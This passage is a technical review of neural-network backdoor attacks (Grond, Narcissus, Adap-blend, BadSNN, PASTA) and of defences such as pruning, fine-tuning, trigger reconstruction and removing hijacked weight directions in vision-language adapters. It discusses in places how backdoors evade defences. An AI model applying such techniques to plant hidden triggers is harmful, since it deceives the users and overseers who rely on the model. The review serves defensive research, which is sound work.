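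Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced Adap-blend's attack success rate to 1.56%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 14.11 points. Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 6.26 points and left an attack success rate of 67.73%. A defender who accepts a loss of no more than 4 points could use none of these four defences. Some of the accuracy loss may come from the defence's settings, since Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also lowered clean accuracy by 9.09 points against BadNets. Pruning fewer neurons might give better results against both attacks.

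### Evidence that neurons are shared

A backdoor can survive pruning because the defence ranked the neurons badly, so a high attack success rate (ASR) after pruning does not show that the backdoor and the clean task share neurons. Xu and Koffas pruned networks backdoored by existing attacks, ranking neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC). This removed the backdoors and kept accuracy high, which is evidence against sharing. This suggests that Narcissus and Adap-blend survived because the scores used by practical defences missed backdoor neurons that could have been removed without much loss of accuracy.

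A second analysis gives a different impression. Let $g(x)$ be the features that reach the last layer $f_L$. Xu and Koffas search for a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-\ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)+\lambda|m|\Big]$$

over a small set of clean images. The mask should keep the features that support the correct answer and leave behind those that lead to errors. In a model with a prominent backdoor, the features left behind produce a very high error. WaNet, IAD and Bpp, which every pruning defence in the comparison reduced to below 20%, showed this pattern. Narcissus, Adap-blend and AdvDoor had less prominent backdoor features.

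However, less prominent features are not necessarily shared. AdvDoor belongs to the same group, but Lipschitz-based pruning cut its ASR to 6.13%. The analysis also never applies the trigger, so it does not identify the neurons that respond to it.

Veldanda and Garg directly observed clean inputs activating the backdoor neurons in their face recogniser, which is the clearest case of unintended neuron sharing. Ordinary training choices were enough to produce this, so two models poisoned with the same data can differ in how well they resist pruning.

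### Poisoned timing in spiking networks

A spiking network's neurons add up their input over time and send a pulse, or spike, when the total crosses a threshold. Such networks suit event cameras, which record each change in brightness at a pixel together with its time. The attack in *Temporal Poisoning* changes only the times of these events. Its two effective triggers squeeze all the events of a recording into a short burst or move them towards the beginning. Each pixel keeps the same number of events, so the trigger doesn't change an image made by adding up the whole recording.

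This clean-label attack was tested on three datasets and two architectures, a convolutional network and a transformer. The defender applied dormancy-based pruning to the layer before the classifier, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 4 points. ASR did not change in three of the six settings. In the other three it fell by 12, 25 and 28 percentage points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 over three training runs. These averages are too uncertain to show whether pruning had any real effect.

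*Temporal Poisoning* attributes the resistance to neurons shared with clean inputs, but does not test this at the level of neurons. The researchers also did not prune the same networks after ordinary poisoning with changed labels, so the results do not isolate the effect of keeping labels correct. The order of training may also contribute to the resistance. The networks learned the clean task before they were trained on poisoned recordings, so they may have adapted useful neurons they already had instead of developing new ones.

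Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual activation patterns among the training examples of one class, detected all the recordings with the burst trigger in two of the convolutional networks, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It used average firing rates from the layer that the defender had pruned, so the trigger changed that layer's activity even in a network where deleting the least active neurons had no effect on ASR. Pruning might work better in that network if the defender ranked neurons by how much the trigger changes their activity, provided that the defender can obtain or reconstruct the trigger.

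### BadSNN and the collapse of clean accuracy

*BadSNN* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) plants a backdoor in spiking networks without putting a trigger in the training data. The attacker controls training and shows the network some target-class images twice, once with the normal firing threshold and once with a different one. The network learns to associate unusual spiking with the target class. After training, the attacker finds small changes to an image that produce such spiking, and supplies the model with its threshold set between the two used in training. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent.

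| Dataset | No defence | Lipschitz-based pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.22 / 82.66 | 83.83 / 72.59 | 28.93 / 98.43 |
| GTSRB | 87.43 / 84.99 | 3.33 / 100 | 11.05 / 99.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.18 / 74.23 | 66.73 / 6.66 | 1.07 / 100 |

Miah and colleagues' table gives only weak support to their conclusion that the backdoor strongly resists pruning because it is entangled with clean neurons. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the BadSNN model had an ASR of almost exactly 100% and an accuracy of almost exactly 1% on CIFAR-100. A network that assigned the target label to every image would get the same results, because the dataset has a hundred equally common classes. Pruning also reduced the models with BadNets, Blend and WaNet backdoors to about 1% accuracy, so the collapse was not specific to BadSNN. The defence or its settings may not suit these spiking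 networks.

BadSNN survived pruning in a usable network only under Lipschitz-based pruning on CIFAR-10, where it kept an attack success rate of 72.59%. Blend and WaNet had higher rates in the same test, at 99.22% and 99.01%. On CIFAR-100, Lipschitz-based pruning removed BadSNN's backdoor, and accuracy rose by 5.55 points. Miah and colleagues did not delete the neurons most affected by the trigger, which would have tested whether the backdoor was entangled with the clean task.

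### A trigger that works anywhere in a vision transformer

A vision transformer uses attention to calculate how much each patch of an image should influence the others. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found in *PASTA* that a trigger trained in one patch often works in others. They trained with a faint trigger in the centre of the image, then placed it in each of the 196 patches in turn and measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of 79.76%. In small convolutional networks, the average over all positions was about 10%.

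This attack trains with the trigger in several positions, adjusting the trigger and the model in turn. It penalises visible changes to the image and changes in the model's attention, with an aim similar to that of attacks that deliberately match clean and triggered activations. Its attack success rate averaged 99.13% over all patches and four datasets.

A backdoor whose trigger works anywhere in an image may still depend on only a few neurons. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so one small group of neurons could detect the trigger wherever it appears. Pruning that group would then disable the backdoor in every position.

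The main robustness claim in *PASTA* is about defences made for vision transformers. The defences that Liu and colleagues describe cover the patch with the most attention, or drop and shuffle patches. They change the input but not the neurons, so success against them is little evidence that an attack would survive pruning. The pruning result for *DF-LoGiT* is more relevant to vision transformers, but its attacker deliberately wrote the backdoor into non-dormant neurons.

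### What these attacks cost

BadNets, Blend, Narcissus and Adap-blend have a major advantage over Grond because they need no control over training. But a victim who trains the model can search the attacker's data for poison. All four attacks altered 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Narcissus can alter only images in the target class, so it altered half of that class. According to Liu and colleagues, a Narcissus attacker also needs examples of the target class and some images from outside the dataset.

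Without a defense, all four attacks had a success rate above 99% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet200, Narcissus reached only 81.28%, compared with 91.03% for BadNets. The Narcissus trigger has twice the pixel limit of Grond's on CIFAR-10. Adap-blend mixes a cartoon picture into the image at 20% strength, which a person may notice.

Xu and Koffas also used Adap-patch, a variant of Adap-blend that uses patches, to test a method for finding poisoned training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt what the network learns about ordinary objects but do not affect the trigger, so the suspect images that the network still classifies as labelled are probably poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the method found 494 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 570 of 49,500 clean ones. At 0.3%, it found only 86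 of 150 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3,825 clean ones.

A defender can also look for triggers once the model is in use. One detector that Xu and Koffas tested, IBD-PSC, caught every triggered image for BadNets and Blend, but only 53.95% for Adap-blend, with false alarms on 11.77% of clean images.

The timing attack needs very little altered data in some cases. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits recorded with an event camera, altering 59 recordings, less than 0.1% of the training set, was enough for an ASR of 100%. On a smaller dataset of hand gestures, altering 48 of the 97 target-class recordings gave the convolutional network an ASR of 84%. The transformer's accuracy on the same dataset fell from 93% to 70% or less. A defender can detect the altered timing with a simple check of how events are distributed over time, which found all the recordings with either effective trigger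 at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

BadSNN leaves no altered images to find, but it lowers accuracy by 4 to 11 points compared with a clean model. It also depends on a non-standard firing threshold. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is less effective at the normal threshold, so a customer could weaken the backdoor without pruning by restoring that threshold. *PASTA* also needs a supply-chain attacker. It poisons only 1% to 2% of the data and changes accuracy by less than one point on three datasets, but on the full ImageNet dataset accuracy drops from 77.34% to 73.38%.

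## Repairs that do not need the backdoor to sit in a few neurons

A defender who cannot find neurons to delete can still change the weights between neurons. In the three-class example of the 2018 attack, neuron A outputs 4.0 on clean images and 9.0 on triggered ones. When its output is $a$, it adds $0.5a$ to the correct class's score and gives the attacker's class a score of $a-4$. Deleting A ruins the clean task, but halving the weight from A to the attacker's class does not. The attacker's class then scores 0.5 × 9.0 − 4 = 0.5 on a triggered image, and the correct class wins with 4.5.

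Retraining can make this change, but clean images provide only a weak training signal for it because the attacker's class already scores lowest on them. Most retraining repairs therefore add something to ordinary fine-tuning to target the backdoor.

### Five retraining repairs against Grond

Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on clean images. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) uses sharpness-aware minimisation to shrink unusually large weights, which tend to belong to backdoor neurons. Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) searches for input changes that cause misclassification and trains the model to classify correctly despite them. Feature shift tuning (FST) pushes the model away from its original features during retraining, assuming that clean and backdoor features can be separated. BTI-DBF trains a generator to reconstruct the trigger, then trains the model so that the reconstructed trigger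 no longer affects its output.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues ran all five on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The defender had 2,500 clean images for BTI-DBF and 500 for each of the others. The table gives Grond's results at a 5% poisoning rate, and its last column shows how many of the twelve older attacks kept an ASR above 60%.

| Repair | Clean accuracy, Grond | ASR, Grond | Older attacks above 60% |
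|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.43% | 98.04% | 12 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.75% | 94.28% | 5 |
| FT-SAM | 92.02% | 80.07% | 0 |
| I-BAU | 90.39% | 93.92% | 2 |
| FST | 93.27% | 99.92% | 2 |
| BTI-DBF | 91.88% | 99.00% | 4 |

Blend and Adap-blend both kept a higher attack success rate (ASR) than Grond after ordinary fine-tuning, so surviving it does not set Grond apart. FT-SAM is much harder to survive. It reduced the ASR of ten of the twelve older attacks to 5.24% or less, and that of the other two, Narcissus and Adap-blend, to 23.98% and 22.40%.

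Grond replaces large weights during training, but this probably explains only part of the difference. Without the replacement, a model with Grond's trigger still had an ASR of 51.77% after FT-SAM. AdvDoor uses the same trigger and doesn't replace weights either, yet its ASR fell to 1.23%, so something else in how the attacker poisons and trains the model must also matter.

The I-BAU result is surprising because I-BAU searches for small input changes that cause misclassification, and Grond's trigger is such a change. But many different small changes can cause misclassification, and making a model resist the ones I-BAU finds may not protect it against the attacker's trigger.

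FST and BTI-DBF can alter every weight, but they assume that the backdoor is separable in the model's features rather than its neurons. Grond's trigger uses features of the target class, so this assumption is doubtful. BTI-DBF also depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger. When used as a detector, it flagged only 3 of 20 Grond models at this poisoning rate, which suggests that its reconstructions were often poor.

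Poisoning less data weakened Grond somewhat, but its attack success rate (ASR) never fell below 76.92% across three poisoning rates and five repairs. On GTSRB, FT-SAM reduced Grond's ASR to 71.84%. On ImageNet200, Grond's ASR was still 95.05% after FT-SAM, but FT-SAM was a weaker repair there, leaving AdvDoor at 98.90% and Narcissus at 83.37%.

Retraining did better against some other attacks that survive pruning. None of the four pruning defences could remove Adap-blend without losing too much accuracy, but FST reduced its ASR to 1.19% and lowered accuracy by 1.83 points. FT-SAM reduced DFST's ASR to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.53 points. The other attack that withstood FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 is the sequential backdoor of Pham and colleagues, who designed it to resist fine-tuning.

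### Masks whose inverse keeps the backdoor

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, return to pruning but learn what to delete instead of scoring neurons by a fixed rule. Their pruning mask is meant to remove the backdoor when applied, while its inverse is meant to preserve it. A mask that deleted only useless parameters would fail the second goal, because the network under its inverse would not respond to a trigger.

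The defender doesn't have the trigger, so the method searches for one while learning the mask. An inner step uses the inverse mask to produce candidate triggers, one perturbation for each clean image. An outer step refines the mask to suppress the backdoor without harming clean accuracy. If the inverse mask isolates the backdoor well, the candidates should come closer to the real trigger, which should improve the mask.

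The method also learns to identify parameters that are critical to both the clean task and the backdoor. A rule that can only keep or delete a whole neuron fails on these shared parameters, but a mask over individual weights could do better. In the three-class example, deleting only A's connection to the attacker's class leaves that class with a score of −4 on every image, and the correct class wins with or without the trigger. However, A can then no longer help the network recognise genuine members of the attacker's class.

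Dunnett and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier pruning methods, works well with little clean data and is competitive with the best retraining methods. They also find it particularly good at restoring the correct label to triggered images. ASR does not measure this, since a repaired model that gives every triggered image a wrong label other than the attacker's target still has an ASR of zero.

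These comparisons rank the method among defences but do not show how well it would work against Grond. Deleting Grond's neurons in order of their true trigger-activated change (TAC) damaged clean accuracy, so a successful mask would have to separate backdoor behaviour from clean behaviour in a way that the TAC of whole neurons does not reveal.

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on the features

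Iwahana and colleagues estimate TAC without the trigger and use the estimate for retraining. They work with the features that enter the final classification layer, because a backdoor's effects in earlier layers can change the label only through these features. Their version of TAC is signed, and its sign shows whether the trigger raises or lowers each feature.

For each class $k$, the defender looks for the smallest shift $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

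$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(\hat{x}_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\text{ for all images } i \text{ and classes } j\neq k$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ contains the features of clean image $i$, and $w_k$ contains the final layer's weights for class $k$. For each rival class, only the image hardest to move matters, so a problem with ten classes has nine constraints. A standard solver finds the exact answer. The constraints leave out the final layer's biases, so the shift may not move every image if the biases differ much between classes.

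Suppose there are two features and one rival class, $w_k-w_j$ is (3, 4), and the hardest image has a margin of −10. The shortest shift that adds 10 to the margin is (1.2, 1.6), and its length is 2. If the hardest image had a margin of −5, a shift of length 1 would be enough. Iwahana and colleagues argue that backdoor training moves the target class's boundary towards the clean images, so the target class should need an unusually short shift.

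To find the target class, they calculate how many standard deviations each class's shift length is from the mean over all classes. On CIFAR-10, they flag any class whose shift length is more than 2 standard deviations below the mean. Across six attacks, the target class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the mean, and no other class was more than 0.55 below.

An attacker with two target classes could defeat this check. If the two targets need equally short shifts and the other eight classes all need the same longer shift, the targets' shifts are exactly 2 standard deviations below the mean, and the rule flags neither. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single target class and leave multiple targets for future work.

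The repair then retrains the model to give clean images their correct labels both as they are and after the shift:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(c(\hat{x}_i+s_p),y_i\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the flagged class, $c$ is the final layer and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. This gives retraining the pressure on the backdoor that clean images alone do not provide.

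Iwahana and colleagues also used this estimate for pruning, which makes their experiment unusually informative. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent, averaged over six attacks on ResNet-18. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset | No defence | Pruning | Pruning, then ordinary fine-tuning | Retraining with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.73 / 99.71 | 90.69 / 46.02 | 93.52 / 47.87 | 92.24 / 2.43 |
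| GTSRB | 94.23 / 98.95 | 93.91 / 34.95 | 94.77 / 58.66 | 93.94 / 2.39 |
| TinyImageNet | 62.16 / 99.82 | 58.41 / 16.84 | 58.94 / 0.17 | 58.88 / 0.41 |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, pruning failed even with a better estimate of which neurons respond to the trigger. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, pruning lowered the attack success rate to 37.74%, but fine-tuning the pruned network raised it back to 100%. The comparison slightly disadvantages pruning, because the defender removed a fixed share of neurons instead of continuing until accuracy fell. On TinyImageNet, pruning followed by fine-tuning did as well as the new method.

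The new method's advantage over other retraining repairs depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM had a slightly lower mean ASR (2.02%) and slightly higher accuracy than the new method, but on GTSRB it left a mean ASR of 34.09%. The new method also needs enough clean data. With 1% of the GTSRB training set instead of 5%, it still removed the backdoors but reduced mean accuracy to 70.17%.

The method is untested on Grond, which Iwahana and colleagues cite but do not include among their six attacks, none of which was built to survive pruning. It might still work, because the shift can involve every feature at once and so does not require a few conspicuous neurons. Any successful trigger, including Grond's, must also move the features across the target class's boundary. But many different shifts cross that boundary, and training against the shortest one may not protect against the one that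 Grond's trigger causes. A supply-chain attacker could also train the model so that reaching the target class takes a shift of ordinary length.

Identifying the target class helps the repair but is not essential. When Iwahana and colleagues retrained with shifts towards randomly chosen classes, the mean attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.73%, and accuracy was 1.62 points lower than with the flagged class alone. Hiding the target class would therefore reduce the repaired model's accuracy without necessarily stopping the repair.

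### Removing directions instead of neurons

A backdoor can involve every neuron in a layer and still depend on a single direction in the layer's weights. Suppose a layer reads four inputs, and the attacker has added a detector with weights (½, ½, ½, ½). If the trigger raises each input by 2, the detector's output rises by 4. Deleting one input neuron only reduces that rise to 3, but removing the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) from the weights reduces it to 0. This removal does not affect a clean-task detector with weights (½, ½, −½, −½), because the two directions are perpendicular.

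*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) applies this idea to models that answer questions about images. Such a model has an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that translates between them. The attacker fine-tunes the adapter and gives it to the defender. Since the pretrained adapter is public, the defender can subtract its weights from those of the suspect adapter to get the weight update $\Delta W$, which contains everything the attacker changed.

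Yang and colleagues extract the five strongest directions of this update and compare them with those of an adapter fine-tuned on clean data. Across six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, most directions lay within 30° of the clean ones, but each attack had one that was more than 70° away. They call this direction hijacked because the backdoor diverts it from the task that clean fine-tuning would have used it for, without adding strength to the update. Removing the hijacked directions reduced ASR to 0%.

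A real defender has no clean fine-tuned adapter for comparison, so the method makes a rough one by fine-tuning the pretrained adapter for a few steps on a few clean examples. After only two steps with eight examples each, the hijacked directions found this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found from a fully trained clean adapter. The defender then removes every direction that lies more than 50° from the clean ones:

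$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

where the columns of $D$ are the hijacked directions. The repair does not retrain the suspect model. Yang and colleagues report near-zero ASR with clean performance preserved on two model families, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL.

Yang and colleagues also measured how other repairs affect the hijacked directions. After clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning or Lipschitz-based pruning, the update kept at least 93% of its energy, or squared size, along those directions, compared with at most 17% after their own method. They had to adapt the older defences from image classifiers, which may have put those defences at a disadvantage, but the result fits the example in which deleting single neurons leaves most of the signal.

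One of the six attacks is the sample-specific attack of Li, Li and colleagues, which resisted pruning in image classifiers even though it was not designed to. Grond is not among the six. The method in its present form could not repair a typical Grond model, because the Grond attacker trains the whole classifier and the defender has no public starting weights to subtract.

The method also relies on the backdoor sitting in a few directions instead of a few neurons, and an attacker who knows this could train against it. Since the attacker controls the fine-tuning in this setting, they could penalise any strong direction more than 50° from the clean ones. It is an open question whether a backdoor could still work under that penalty. Yang and colleagues found that the hijacked directions alone gave only a low ASR, so the backdoor already depends partly on directions it shares with the clean task.

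### Comparing a repaired model with a never-poisoned twin

The same repair can perform very differently across experiments. FT-SAM left BadNets with an ASR of 0.48% on GTSRB in tests by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, but 100% in tests by Iwahana and colleagues. Both used a ResNet-18. Iwahana's group poisoned twice as much of the training data but also gave the defender five times as large a share of clean data, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

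Accuracy losses are also hard to interpret. Papers usually report how much accuracy a backdoored model loses under a repair and attribute the loss to removing the backdoor, although the repair might damage any model. *TARE* separates these two effects by training a twin with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poisoned images, and giving it the same repair. Most twins are trained on up to ten poisoned images because BackdoorBench, the public benchmark, does not run without any. A twin qualifies only if its attack success rate (ASR) is below 5%.

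For BadNets on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by 1.01 points and the twins' by only 0.13. Shared adversarial unlearning, another repair, lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by 1.39 points and the twins' by 2.70, so testing it only on backdoored models would underestimate how much accuracy a healthy model loses.

The comparison also exposed a problem in the benchmark. For three of its sixteen attacks, including WaNet, training ends before the scheduled drop in learning rate, so the models are undertrained and fine-tuning appears to improve them. On WaNet twins, three fine-tuning repairs raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When the researchers changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same repairs lowered it by 0.78 points.

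The learning-rate schedule used in training also affected removal. With the normal schedule, the three repairs reduced BadNets' attack success rate (ASR) to 5% or less in all 33 tests. When the learning rate did not fall during training, they did so in only 15. An attacker who controls training also controls the schedule, so a backdoor may become harder to remove for reasons unrelated to its location in the network.

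### How the stopping rule changes the verdict

With pruning defences, the defender also has to decide when to stop pruning. The made-up results below show how much can depend on that decision.

| Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 99% |
| 5% | 91% | 95% |
| 10% | 89% | 60% |
| 15% | 86% | 4% |
| 20% | 84% | 70% |

A defender who accepts a loss of up to 4 points stops pruning at 10% and leaves an ASR of 60%. A researcher who accepts a relative loss of up to 10% and picks the lowest ASR within that limit chooses 15% and reports that the backdoor is gone. A defender who prunes as far as the same limit allows ends at 20%, with an ASR of 70%. Xia and colleagues observed that ASR can rise again in this way when pruning damages the clean task. The model and neuron ranking are the same in all three cases.

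BackdoorBench uses the lowest-ASR rule for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, although a real defender could not apply it without the trigger. *TARE* reanalyzed the saved results using the rule that prunes as far as the accuracy limit allows. For backdoored models, the two rules gave the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs. For every attack, the backdoor counted as removed in the same number of models under both rules, including all eleven for BadNets and six of eight for Blended.

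The choice of rule did change the measured loss for the twins. The two rules agreed in only 35 of 110 twin runs. The twins have no backdoor, so their ASR is near zero at every threshold, and the lowest-ASR rule follows random variation and often barely prunes. Switching from that rule to the one available to a real defender raised the twins' loss from 2.49 to 6.44 points for BadNets and from 1.78 to 6.79 for WaNet.

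For WaNet, the repaired twins were 4.95 points more accurate than the repaired backdoored models under the lowest-ASR rule, which makes it look as if removing the backdoor greatly reduces accuracy. Under the other rule, the difference was −0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A fair test against an attacker like Grond's has to fix the defender's procedure before the attacker trains the model, including the amount of clean data, the settings, the accuracy loss the defender will accept and a stopping rule that uses only clean data. It should also fix the ASR below which the backdoor counts as removed. If these choices were left open, the defender could tune the repair to the attack, or the attacker could choose whichever repair setting fails. The attacker may know all of these choices, since Grond works by training against a known pruning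 rule.

The test also needs several independently trained models, all of which count towards the result. One variant of Grond gave very uneven results after Lipschitz-based pruning, so an attacker who could discard unfavourable runs would look much stronger. *TARE* shows why researchers should also write down their predictions in advance. It predicted that the two stopping rules would give BadNets twins costs within one point of each other, but the difference was 3.95 points.

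*TARE* did not test Grond. A Grond twin would need the same training, including the replacement of large weights after every epoch, but without poisoned images. It might fail the 5% limit on ASR, because Grond's trigger is designed to fool ordinary networks. Such a failure would show how much of Grond's ASR comes from the trigger pattern itself.
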